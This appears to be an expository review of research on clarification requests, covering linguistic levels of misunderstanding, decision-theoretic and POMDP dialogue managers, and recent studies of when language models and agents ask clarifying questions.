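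Many requests at this level concern something the speaker left unsaid. Rodríguez and Schlangen give the example of a person who is told "Turn it on" and asks, "By pushing the red button?" Benotti and Blackburn (2017), in *Modeling the clarification potential of instructions*, trace such questions to conversational implicatures, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what speakers convey without stating it. In Grice's example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, which implies that the garage is open. If the driver asks, "And you think it's open?", the passer-by can confirm this or, without contradicting the original remark, admit that it may have closed.

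Benotti and Blackburn use automated planning to predict these questions. They work out which steps an instruction requires in the current situation. The listener might ask about any step the speaker didn't mention, such as pushing the red button.

Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, argue that earlier researchers had combined two problems at this level. The listener may fail to recognise the speaker's intention, or may recognise it but not yet be ready to adopt it. When someone says "I think that's all" and a colleague asks "Meeting's over?", the colleague is unsure whether the speaker meant to end the meeting. When someone says "I'd say two" and a colleague asks "Why?", the colleague understands the proposal but wants a reason before agreeing to it.

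To test the distinction, Schlöder and Fernández used recordings of four-person groups role-playing a team designing a television remote control. They searched automatically for questions that responded to one speaker and got an answer from the same speaker. Two experts classified the 338 results. They judged that 53 were about recognising an intention, 77 were about adopting one, 78 concerned lower levels, 40 were ambiguous, and 90 were not clarification requests. Both experts marked a third of the questions, with a kappa of 0.76, so trained annotators can draw the distinction fairly consistently. The search missed about half of the clarification requests, including any that nobody answered, so these counts don't reliably show how common each type is.

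*Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake*, by Schlöder and Fernández, explains these requests in terms of the conditions for accepting a proposal. The speaker needs a reason for making it, the listener must have no reason against it, and both need the relevant knowledge and ability. A listener who asks "How do you know?" is questioning the speaker's knowledge, while one who asks "How do you do it?" lacks the knowledge to comply. In one conversation, a speaker suggests that the listener pick up some fishing magazines. The listener asks "Why?" and the speaker replies, "Well why not?" Cooperative listeners normally accept a suggestion unless they have an objection, so the speaker asks for the objection instead of giving a reason.

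Requests about adopting an intention are the hardest to separate from ordinary questions, and some annotators in a pilot for the 2015 study struggled to tell them apart. A listener who asks "How do you do it?" can't yet act on the instruction, so the question fits the usual definition of a clarification request. But someone who asks "Why should we do this?" may understand the instruction perfectly and be able to follow it, but be unwilling to without a good reason.

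### A recipe for annotators

Benotti and Blackburn later turned their test for clarification requests into a procedure for annotating whole conversations. The annotator keeps a list of open proposals. For each new turn, the annotator asks whether it would still make sense if the listener had just shown full success with an open proposal, for example by saying "Ok, I did it." If it wouldn't, the turn is a clarification request, and the annotator checks the four levels in sequence to find the source of the problem. Once the listener has carried out a proposal, it is no longer open to clarification.

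They tried this on 15 long conversations and set one aside because the player receiving directions barely spoke. In each conversation, one player had a map and directed a second player through a virtual building while watching the second player's view on a screen. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 before they discussed their disagreements.

The procedure can identify requests that don't look like questions. For example, one player says they have to put an object in cabinet nine, and the other replies, "yeah they're not numbered". The reply is a statement, but the second player uses it to show that they can't identify the cabinet. Benotti and Blackburn classified this remark at the level of uptake in 2017 and at the level of recognition in 2021, so the boundary between the levels is not always obvious.

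They then compared their results with those of three earlier studies. The first row of the table gives requests as a percentage of turns, and the other rows give percentages of requests.

| | General conversation | Travel booking by telephone | Building a model plane | Directions in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per 100 turns | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Attention | 10% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
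| Perception | 31% | 32% | 12% | 9% |
| Recognition | 47% | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Uptake | 2% | 12% | 22% | 53% |
| Other | 10% | 13% | 16% | 4% |

Benotti and Blackburn's table gives 53% for uptake in the game. They also give 65%, but that matches their 2017 finding from a single conversation of 449 turns, so 53% is the safer figure.

They suggest several reasons why uptake accounts for so many of the requests in the game. One player knew the task and the other didn't, so it was clear who could answer. A failed action showed at once that something was wrong. The players also expected to lose money for pressing the wrong buttons, so they had a reason to check first. These explanations are plausible, but the four sets of conversations differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one.

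Some of the increase may also come from the definitions. The original scheme for general conversation had no reading for uptake, whereas Benotti and Blackburn's test also counts questions about how to carry out an instruction. Different definitions gave quite different figures for the travel bookings. Rieser and Moore attributed 8% of the requests to problems with intention, while Benotti and Blackburn put 12% at the level of uptake. Schlöder and Fernández's figure was about 20%, apparently because they included questions such as "Per day?" after the agent quotes a price for car hire.

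### When a listener ought to ask

These counts cover only the requests people made, not the times a listener was unsure and guessed or let the matter drop, so they can't show how often someone should have asked. A low count also doesn't mean that people understood each other. Benotti and Blackburn argue that too much uncertainty tends to make people ask less, because they prefer to ask when they have a good guess to offer.

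Rieser and Moore use their figures to advise designers that a system should ask as soon as the problem arises and offer a guess instead of asking the user to repeat. When a customer gave a date without a month, for example, the travel agent proposed the most reasonable month. This advice is useful once a system has already decided to ask.

Schlangen comes closer to a rule for making that decision. Dialogue systems of the time relied on the speech recogniser's confidence score. They asked for a repeat when it was low, checked their interpretation when it was middling, and went ahead when it was high. Schlangen proposed combining this score with confidence at the other levels. Suppose a British travel system can't tell whether a caller asked for a train to Brighton or Boston. No train runs from Britain to Boston, so the system can settle on Brighton without asking. Schlangen used this principle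 in an experimental appointment-scheduling program, but he had to set its thresholds by hand to get the behaviour he wanted, which he acknowledged was ad hoc.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score measures only how likely an interpretation is to be right. If an office assistant is 80% sure which Peter should receive a file, it could reasonably send him the lunch menu without asking, but it should check before sending him everyone's salaries.

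## Weighing a question against its cost in spoken dialogue systems

By 2000, dialogue engineers had begun to assign numerical penalties to mistakes and to questions, so that their systems could weigh one against the other. They worked mostly on telephone services and robots, whose speech recognisers were often wrong.

### Confidence thresholds

Commercial systems accepted, checked or rejected each of the recogniser's guesses according to its confidence score, but no cut-off cleanly separates right guesses from wrong ones. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) gives figures for three questions in AT&T's telephone systems. The recogniser's top guess was right 92.1% of the time for yes/no questions, but only 77.6% when callers named a city and state. For the city question, the correct-accept rate was 60.3% and the false-accept rate was 4.9%. A higher cut-off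 would accept fewer wrong guesses but reject more right ones.

A system that accepts a wrong guess may then ask sensible clarification questions about the wrong thing. In a call to a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University, the system asked for the caller's full name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The caller had never mentioned Athens, but the system asked whether they meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "Neither", and the system apologised and repeated the question. The caller eventually said "Georgia" before asking to start over.

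Thresholds also waste evidence, because the system judges each guess separately. Suppose the cut-off is 0.40 and a caller names the same city twice. The recogniser guesses that city both times, with a score just under 0.40. The system rejects both guesses, although together they are fairly strong evidence. Recognisers also produce a ranked list of alternatives. Williams reports that when the top entry is wrong, the right one is further down the list about half the time. A city that comes second on two successive lists may be the best candidate overall, but a system that uses only the top entry will miss it.

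Engineers also had no principled way to choose the cut-offs. Williams, Poupart and Young, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, point out that earlier researchers sorted scores into bands such as high, medium and low without showing how many bands to use or where to divide them. When they built a system with bands for comparison, they tried several methods and kept the one that produced the highest reward. Even ideal bands would not account for how serious a mistake would be.

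### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. Suppose a caller wants a ticket to Boston or Austin, and the system assigns probability 0.7 to Boston and 0.3 to Austin. Booking the right ticket scores 10, booking the wrong one scores −50, and asking a question scores −1. The caller answers truthfully, and the system recognizes the answer correctly.

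- **Acting now:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8
- **Asking first:** 10 − 1 = 9

Before the cost of the question is subtracted, the expected value is 10 with the answer and −8 without it, so the value of the information is 18, far more than the question costs. If *p* is the probability of the more likely city, acting at once is better than asking only when 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 9, which requires *p* to be above 59/60, or about 98.3%.

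Now suppose the caller can exchange a wrong ticket cheaply but is in a great hurry. A wrong ticket is worth −5, and asking a question subtracts 5. Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, while asking yields 10 − 5 = 5. The caller's answer would add only 4.5, less than the 5 that asking subtracts, so the system should issue the ticket to Boston without asking. With these numbers, acting is better whenever *p* is above two thirds.

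For two candidates and a reliable answer, the general rule is to ask when

(1 − *p*) × (value of the right action − value of the wrong action) > cost of the question.

The system was 70% sure in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone would have treated them alike.

The value of information also depends on what else the system can do. If it could pass the caller to a human operator, and that outcome were worth 0, the best choice without asking in the first case would be worth 0 instead of −8. The value of the answer would fall from 18 to 10, which is still enough to make asking the best choice.

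### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

If a question costs nothing, an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by asking it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should collect more evidence.

The proof is short. Before asking, the reasoner can identify the action with the highest expected value. After asking, they can still take that action whatever the answer turns out to be, and on average this gives them exactly what they would have had without asking. They will switch to another action only if the answer makes it look better. If *e* stands for a possible answer, *a* for an action and *U* for its value, then

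Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[*U*(*a*)].

The left side is the expected value of choosing an action after hearing the answer, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The two are equal if the same action is best whatever the answer, in which case asking has no benefit and isn't worth any cost.

The theorem assumes that the reasoner chooses by expected value and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It requires that asking not change the options or their value, so it doesn't apply if the last seat might sell while the caller is answering. It can also fail if other people behave differently because they know the reasoner has asked.

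The result is about averages calculated with the reasoner's own probabilities. A true answer can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. A system with a wrong model of how people answer may expect to gain from a question but do worse on average. Questions in conversation also almost always take time or effort.

### Choosing a repair by expected utility

In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2000) applied this kind of calculation to grounding. They suggested that people seem to compare the cost of asking for clarification now with the cost of sorting out a misunderstanding later. This is close to the principle of least collaborative effort, but with probabilities and utilities that a program can calculate.

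The Quartet architecture tracks uncertainty at four levels adapted from Herbert Clark's, from whether the user is addressing the system to whether the two are engaged in the same activity. It does this with Bayesian networks, which represent variables and the probabilities that link them. The evidence includes the recogniser's confidence, how well the sentence parses and whether the user is facing the camera. Quartet then calculates the expected utility of each possible response and chooses the one with the highest.

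One program built this way, the Bayesian Receptionist, handled front-desk requests on Microsoft's campus. When a visitor explained at some length that a friend was on the third floor and asked whether to call him, the speech recogniser badly garbled the request. The visitor was clearly looking at the camera, so the most likely failure was in identifying the words. The program said it might not have heard properly and asked the visitor to repeat the request.

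Another program, Presenter, moved PowerPoint slides on spoken command. If the speaker turned away to address the audience, doing nothing usually had the highest expected utility, because the words were probably not meant for the program. In another example, the user kept correcting Presenter for taking the wrong action. At first, its best response was to confirm its guess about what the user wanted. After the third turn, stepping outside the conversation to find the cause of the trouble had a higher expected utility than confirming.

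When Quartet looks for the cause of a problem, it uses value of information to decide what to ask. For example, it might suggest a different microphone or ask whether other people have come into the area. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of observations, so Paek and Horvitz recommend a greedy approximation that considers only the next one. Their selected example interactions show that the method is workable, but they don't compare Quartet's success rate with another system's, so they don't show how much it helps. Horvitz and Paek also applied for a US patent on the idea in 2001, titled *System and method providing utility-based decision making about clarification dialog*.

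A system that looks only one step ahead can undervalue a question. In the example of the caller with the costly tickets, suppose the system now mishears one answer in ten, taking "Boston" for "Austin" or the reverse. If it asks and hears "Boston", its belief in Boston rises from 70% to about 95%. Issuing the ticket at that point has an expected value of about 7.3.

The system must now decide whether to ask again. If it hears "Boston" a second time, it will choose Boston. If it hears "Austin", the two answers cancel out, its belief in Boston returns to 70%, and Boston is still the better guess. Since neither answer would change its choice, a greedy calculation, which considers only one further question, gives that question a value of zero. But after hearing "Austin", the system could ask a third time instead of issuing a ticket. With that option included, asking again has an expected value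 of about 8.3 after costs, which is better than issuing a ticket now.

### Dialogue as a POMDP

A POMDP manager makes this longer calculation. Jason Williams and Steve Young set out an influential version in *Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems* (2007). Williams explains its parts:

- The **hidden state** consists of the caller's goal, what the caller actually just said, and a history of what the caller and system have discussed and confirmed.
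- The **actions** include asking for a city, confirming one, and printing a ticket.
- The **observation** is the recogniser's output, which may be wrong.
- The **reward** is positive for the right ticket, negative for the wrong one, and slightly negative for each question.

After each action *a* and observation *o*, the system calculates a new belief *b*′ from the old belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = *k* × P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

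The sum is the predicted probability of the new state *s*′, given the old belief and the ways the state may have changed. The term before it is the probability of this observation if *s*′ is the true state. The constant *k* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the belief is again 70% for Boston and 30% for Austin, and the caller's goal stays the same. The recogniser identifies either city correctly 80% of the time and otherwise returns the other. If it returns "Austin", the weight for Austin is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the weight for Boston is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives Austin 63% and Boston 37%. If the caller repeats the name and the recogniser returns "Austin" again, the belief in Austin rises to 87%, whereas a threshold system that rejected both results would gain no information from them.

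The best policy maximises the expected total reward for the conversation. Many versions discount later rewards slightly, which favours shorter conversations. Asking a question is one of the actions the policy can choose, so designers don't need a separate rule for when to clarify.

Earlier researchers had used Markov decision processes (MDPs), which also plan ahead but treat the current state as known. An MDP manager for flight bookings might track how much of the booking is complete. If the recogniser gets the destination wrong, the manager has only that version of the caller's goal and no record of how uncertain it is.

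### Tests against simpler managers

Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype robot for nursing homes. Flo could tell people the time, their medication schedule or what was on television, and could move to the kitchen or bedroom. Its onboard microphone picked up a lot of noise. The model had 13 states and 20 actions, 10 of them questions.

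The robot, Flo, earned 100 points for satisfying a request. It lost about as many for most wrong actions and was penalised heavily for driving off at the wrong time, but it lost almost none for asking a question. In one exchange, a user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom. Flo asked where to go, and the speech recogniser returned "that that hello be". Flo then asked the user to confirm the place, got a noisy phrase containing "the bedroom", and went there.

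The full POMDP could not be solved exactly, so Roy and colleagues summarised each belief by its most likely state and its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Over 100 simulated dialogues, this approximate POMDP manager averaged 230.7 points per dialogue, against 49.7 for the MDP manager. The POMDP manager took longer to satisfy each request but made fewer serious mistakes.

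They also tried both managers with three people, who labelled each of the robot's responses as correct, acceptable or wrong.

| | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request, POMDP | Time per request, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| User 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| User 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The recogniser generally did worse with the second user's speech, and the POMDP manager took longer with that user but avoided most of the errors. The third user was much easier to recognise, and the two managers earned similar rewards with that user. This is expected if questions are most useful when the evidence is poor. Three users are too few to establish the size of the effect, and Roy and colleagues call the user test preliminary.

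Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2001), in *Spoken Dialogue Management as Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, extended the approach with hidden states for kinds of trouble such as different sources of recognition error. They found that POMDP managers outperformed MDP ones.

Williams and Young tested their model on a small travel problem. A simulated caller wanted to travel between two of three cities, which gave six possible trips. The model had 1,944 states, each combining a trip, something the caller might say and a possible dialogue history. The system earned 10 points for issuing the right ticket, lost 10 for the wrong one, and lost 1 for each question. The planner searched for a good policy using a sample of 500 beliefs instead of every possible one.

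They compared the POMDP manager with an MDP manager and three hand-written ones modelled on commercial practice. As recognition errors increased, all the managers received less reward, but the POMDP manager's lead grew. Williams and colleagues had earlier used a similar three-city problem to examine confidence scores, and found that hand-written managers improved significantly when they used a POMDP's belief instead of a single guess. Some of the advantage of POMDPs therefore comes from combining evidence better, not only from planning when to ask.

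The simulations favoured the POMDP managers because the simulated users behaved according to the same probabilities that the planner had used. The planner's model of the user was therefore exactly right, which may not be the case with real callers.

### Learning about the user

Doshi and Roy (2007), in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, tried to make dialogue management less dependent on a correct model. Their system ran a robotic wheelchair, and the hidden state was the user's intended destination. A misunderstanding could send the wheelchair toward the wrong room. But it was hard to predict how often a recogniser would confuse two destinations, and collecting enough data from volunteers was slow.

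Doshi and Roy gave the system a range of possible values for each probability instead of a fixed one. A designer supplies a first guess and states how many imaginary observations it counts as. Ten real observations carry as much weight as a guess that counts as 10, but they hardly change one that counts as 1,000. After each successful conversation, the system works out the most likely sequence of user intentions, adds the new observations to its counts, and partly recalculates its policy. The learning system outperformed a hand-coded model both in simulation and on the wheelchair.

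The system was also uncertain about the rewards, including how much clarification the user would tolerate before getting frustrated. Its questions were about the current destination and were not meant to resolve that uncertainty. It planned using the average value of each unknown quantity, as though it would learn nothing more about the user. Doshi and Roy point out that a system using this approach may never try the action that would show its model to be wrong, because it always takes the action it currently rates highest.

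### Inferring a goal without asking

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by watching them. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, modelled a person pursuing a goal the assistant can't observe. The assistant sees the person's actions, updates its belief about the goal, and chooses actions that reduce the total cost of reaching it.

In one test game, a player moves around a grid to collect resources such as wood or gold and has to open a door to enter each new square. The assistant can open doors for the player. Suppose wood and gold are equally likely goals at first. If the player is 90% likely to step east when going for wood but 30% likely when going for gold, a step east raises the probability that the goal is wood to 75%. The assistant can now open the next door on the way to the wood or wait for another step.

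Here, waiting provides some of the information that a question would. It takes time, but the player doesn't have to explain anything. The method relies on a model of how people act when they have a given goal, and it is less useful when the first observable action itself causes the damage.

In a longer 2014 article with the same title, Fern and colleagues named the general problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. This makes it one of the hardest problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. For a more restricted class of problems, though, they proved that a simple short-sighted policy performs nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. Their assistants substantially reduced users' effort in two games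 and in a program for finding computer folders.

### Practical objections

The recommendation to ask is only as reliable as the rewards used to calculate it, and designers largely made these up. Williams reports that in practice they tried different rewards until the resulting policy looked reasonable. The calculation is therefore partly circular, because the designer's sense of when a system should ask helps set the rewards that determine when it asks.

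If callers' answers were always clear, the rewards in the three-city problem would make a question worthwhile whenever the system was less than 95% sure. With the rewards used in some of Flo's exchanges (100 for a correct response, −100 for a wrong one and −1 for a question), the threshold would be 99.5%. A threshold this high would help explain why Roy and colleagues found that their robot was overly cautious and asked too many verification questions. They suggested giving each further question a larger penalty and adapting the rewards to how satisfied users were.

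Williams suggests working backwards from existing hand-designed systems to find the rewards that would make their behaviour optimal. This is inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published algorithms in 2000. Designers would no longer have to invent the rewards, but if the original designers had guessed badly about when to ask, the inferred rewards would reproduce their guesses.

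Exact POMDP policies were also hard to compute. For a cut-down version of Flo's task with only seven states, the exact policy took 729 seconds to compute, while the approximation took less than a second. Realistic tasks are much larger. Williams considers a system that needs four pieces of information, each with 1,000 possible values. That allows 10¹² different goals, and a simple belief update would take on the order of 10⁴⁸ steps. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a 2013 review by Young, Gašić and colleagues, also treats exact solutions as intractable.

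Engineers got around this by ignoring most of the possibilities. One method groups goals together until the conversation provides a reason to separate them. When a caller to a phone directory seems to say "Jason", the system divides the entries into people called Jason and everyone else. If it then hears "Williams", it divides both groups again. It also merges unlikely groups to save time. Another method plans with a few general actions, such as asking for a city, confirming the most likely one or acting on it, instead of treating confirming each city as a separate action. Designers could also impose fixed rules, such as always checking a password before transferring funds. By 2010 such systems were taking calls from the public, although their policies were no longer guaranteed to be the best possible.

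The remaining difficulty was modeling the user. Training a policy took far more conversations than most developers could collect, so they usually trained on simulated users. Williams cites studies in which policies trained on an overly simple simulated user did well with that user but very poorly with more realistic ones. Developers responded by using two models, a simple one for updating the system's belief during a call and a more elaborate one for generating training conversations. If both models misrepresent how people answer, the system can ask at the wrong times even when it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

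## Ambiguous instructions, from typed commands to language-model agents

Speech recognition errors often left telephone dialogue systems uncertain about what a caller wanted. A program that takes typed instructions receives the exact words but may still be unable to identify what they refer to. To handle an unclear instruction, it has to detect the problem, decide whether to ask about it, and ask a question whose answer will help. A system can be good at one of these and bad at another, as in a 2026 test of ten language models, where most could recognise ambiguous questions but hardly ever asked about them.

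### Typed commands in the 1970s

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, controlled a simulated robot hand that moved toy blocks on a table. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) imagined people instructing computers as they would a secretary, with the computer asking for more information if an instruction wasn't clear enough.

SHRDLU asked only when it couldn't work out the meaning from the conversation so far and its knowledge of the blocks. Winograd gives an example of an ambiguity that readers can resolve from what they know, without asking. When city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", readers take "they" to mean the women.

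When a reference was ambiguous, SHRDLU sometimes stopped and sometimes stated an assumption and carried on. In a sample dialogue in *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the user types "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids on the table. The program replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means, and does nothing. In an excerpt in *SHRDLU the Robot*, the user asks what colour "it" is after a question that mentioned several objects. SHRDLU says which object it assumes the user means and gives its colour. The user has to reply only if the assumption is wrong, which works well for a question about colour but less well for an action that is hard to undo.

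SHRDLU could detect ambiguity fairly easily because it had a complete record of a very small world and could count the objects that matched a description.

Databases were a harder case because a query could be about anything in the records. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) described an experimental IBM system that let casual users query a database in English. In a 1974 paper quoted in jpmonteiro's *Codd's Dream*, Edgar Codd had set out the aim of letting such users say what they wanted in their own language. Rendezvous asked about unclear parts of a query, restated the query, and ran it only once the user was satisfied with the interpretation. In 1967, William Woods had already proposed leaving ambiguities to the user as the ultimate solution for general question-answering systems.

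A system that checks every query doesn't have to decide when checking is worthwhile. But its users have to read a restatement each time, and they had some trouble comparing the restatements with what they had typed. If they miss a difference and approve the restatement, the misunderstanding remains.

### Robots that choose what to ask

A robot is often unsure what its sensors have detected, so it can't just count matching objects. Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012) developed a way for a robot to estimate how uncertain it is about each phrase in a command and ask about the most uncertain one. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the pallet on the truck. Two pallets are equally likely, while one of two trucks is 90% likely to be the right one. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for the pallet and about 0.47 bits for the truck, so the robot should ask about the pallet. After the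 person answers, the robot combines the command, the question and the answer in a single probabilistic model.

In 2013 Robin Deits and others in the group extended this approach to choose the type of question as well as its subject. The robot picks the question that should reduce entropy the most. With four equally likely pallets, the entropy is 2 bits. Pointing at one and asking "This one?" would remove about 0.8 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no and leave three candidates. "Which one?" could remove all 2 bits if the robot understands the answer.

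Entropy reduction is a good criterion for choosing between questions but a poor one for deciding whether to ask. If the two pallets hold identical goods, asking which one the person meant still removes one bit of uncertainty, but the value of the information is zero because either pallet will do.

A useful question also has to be worded so that the listener understands it. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem in robots that ask for help after a failure, rather than because an instruction was ambiguous. The robot uses a model of how people interpret language to predict how a listener would understand each possible request. If several parts are lying around, "Hand me the white part under the table" is a better request than "Hand me the part." In a user study, people helped more effectively when the robot chose its requests this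 way than when it used fixed ones.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Language models can respond to requests on almost any subject, so they can't rely on a list of possible referents. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and act on it. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real search queries. Annotators had labelled 575 of these questions ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

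Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family judged whether each question was ambiguous, and most identified the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80% of the time. In a separate task, the models received the questions to answer, and they nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

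The gap is large, but the recognition figures overstate how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled everything ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear instead, and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. The answering task may also have discouraged clarifying questions, because the models were asked for a direct answer. Its categories did not distinguish naming all three actresses from picking one without comment. Naming all three may be more helpful than asking, because it takes one short sentence and the user doesn't have to reply.

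Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made them even less likely to ask. The passages also made them more likely to judge a question clear, whether or not it was. Su and Cardie infer that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question has an answer, without checking whether it has several. They tested fairly old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

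One way to close the gap is to take the decision whether to ask away from the model. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has an agent report two numbers at every step, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how incomplete the user's request seems. An agent shopping online may be unsure because many products look alike, or because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size. Only the second problem calls for a question, but a single confidence score would be low in both cases. When the number for the request reaches a set threshold, the software asks for clarification, whatever action the agent had planned.

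Matsnev tested this with five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. The measure was F1, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the underspecified tasks and few of the others. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept past scores in the agent's memory. The method needs no training, but it relies on the agent's own estimates, and it uses the same threshold whether a mistake would be trivial or serious.

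### Rewarding a question for what the answer adds

Researchers have also trained models to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents a method called CIGAsk. In the paper's main test, a model answers questions about financial tables. In one example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means and then gives the correct figure.

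Training works as follows:

1. The model reads a question and its table. It can ask the user up to three questions before answering.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o, plays the user. It knows exactly what the user wants.
3. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct final answer is, once with the reply and once without it. The more the reply raises this likelihood, the larger the reward for the question.
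4. The model earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how closely it matches the correct one.
5. If annotators labelled the original question ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for having asked and loses 0.3 for not having asked. If the question was clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.
6. The model makes five attempts at each question, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

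The reward in step 3 is

0.3 × [log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)],

with the difference in brackets limited to between −0.5 and 2. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1, and the question earns 0.33. If the user merely repeats the request, the probability stays at about 20% and the question earns nothing.

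The results below are for a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never asks | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses for itself | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
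| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for informative replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the gains and losses in step 5 | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The untrained model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. A version trained only to imitate example conversations never asked. The gains and losses in step 5 had by far the largest effect on when the model asked, while the reward for informative replies improved the answers it gave after asking. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored the replies itself instead of a frozen copy doing so. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

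The trained model still makes many unnecessary clarification requests. Only 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, and if the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the model's requests would concern questions that were already clear. The model may ask too little elsewhere. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries it wasn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 9.4% of them. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that it doesn't ask too much, but according to Su and Cardie, earlier researchers found that more than half of the questions in the wider collection, Natural Questions, have several plausible answers.

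### Rewarding questions the user can answer

A request to fix software may lack several details, some of which the user may not know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about the details that matter most and that the user can supply. They used issues, which are programmers' reports of bugs or missing features, and checked each attempted fix with the project's own tests.

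The study first sorted missing information into six categories, such as error messages, software versions and steps for reproducing a bug. It then used GPT-5 to remove some of these categories from real issues and gave 700 of the resulting versions to a coding agent, whose success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error information was most strongly linked to success, followed by details of how to implement the fix, although the margins of error overlapped. The paper gives two conflicting figures for how often unclear issues lack error information, 65% and 33%, so it is hard to assess its claim that people often leave out less important details and include more important ones, or the reverse.

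To judge whether a user could answer a question, the researchers checked whether the answer appeared in the complete issue but not in the shortened one. A typical answerable request is "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to an error). Few users could answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

CLARITI, with 8 billion parameters, first learned from 3,000 examples of unclear issues and suitable questions. It then practised on 1,000 more issues. Another language model scored each set of questions in four stages:

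1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that aren't near-copies of each other or stock questions that would suit any issue.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the complete issue answers.
4. **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested, using weights from the earlier analysis. Error information has the highest weight, 0.340, and external references the lowest, 0.065.

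The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set that fails one stage scores zero for that stage and every later one. The order matters because a question that the issue already answers would be easy for the user to answer and could otherwise score high on answerability. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't reward successful fixes directly, because running the coding agent after every set of practice questions would have taken too much computing power.

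The test of CLARITI used 250 issues with details removed. The same coding agent attempted every fix after receiving answers to any questions.

| Source of questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None, with details missing | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

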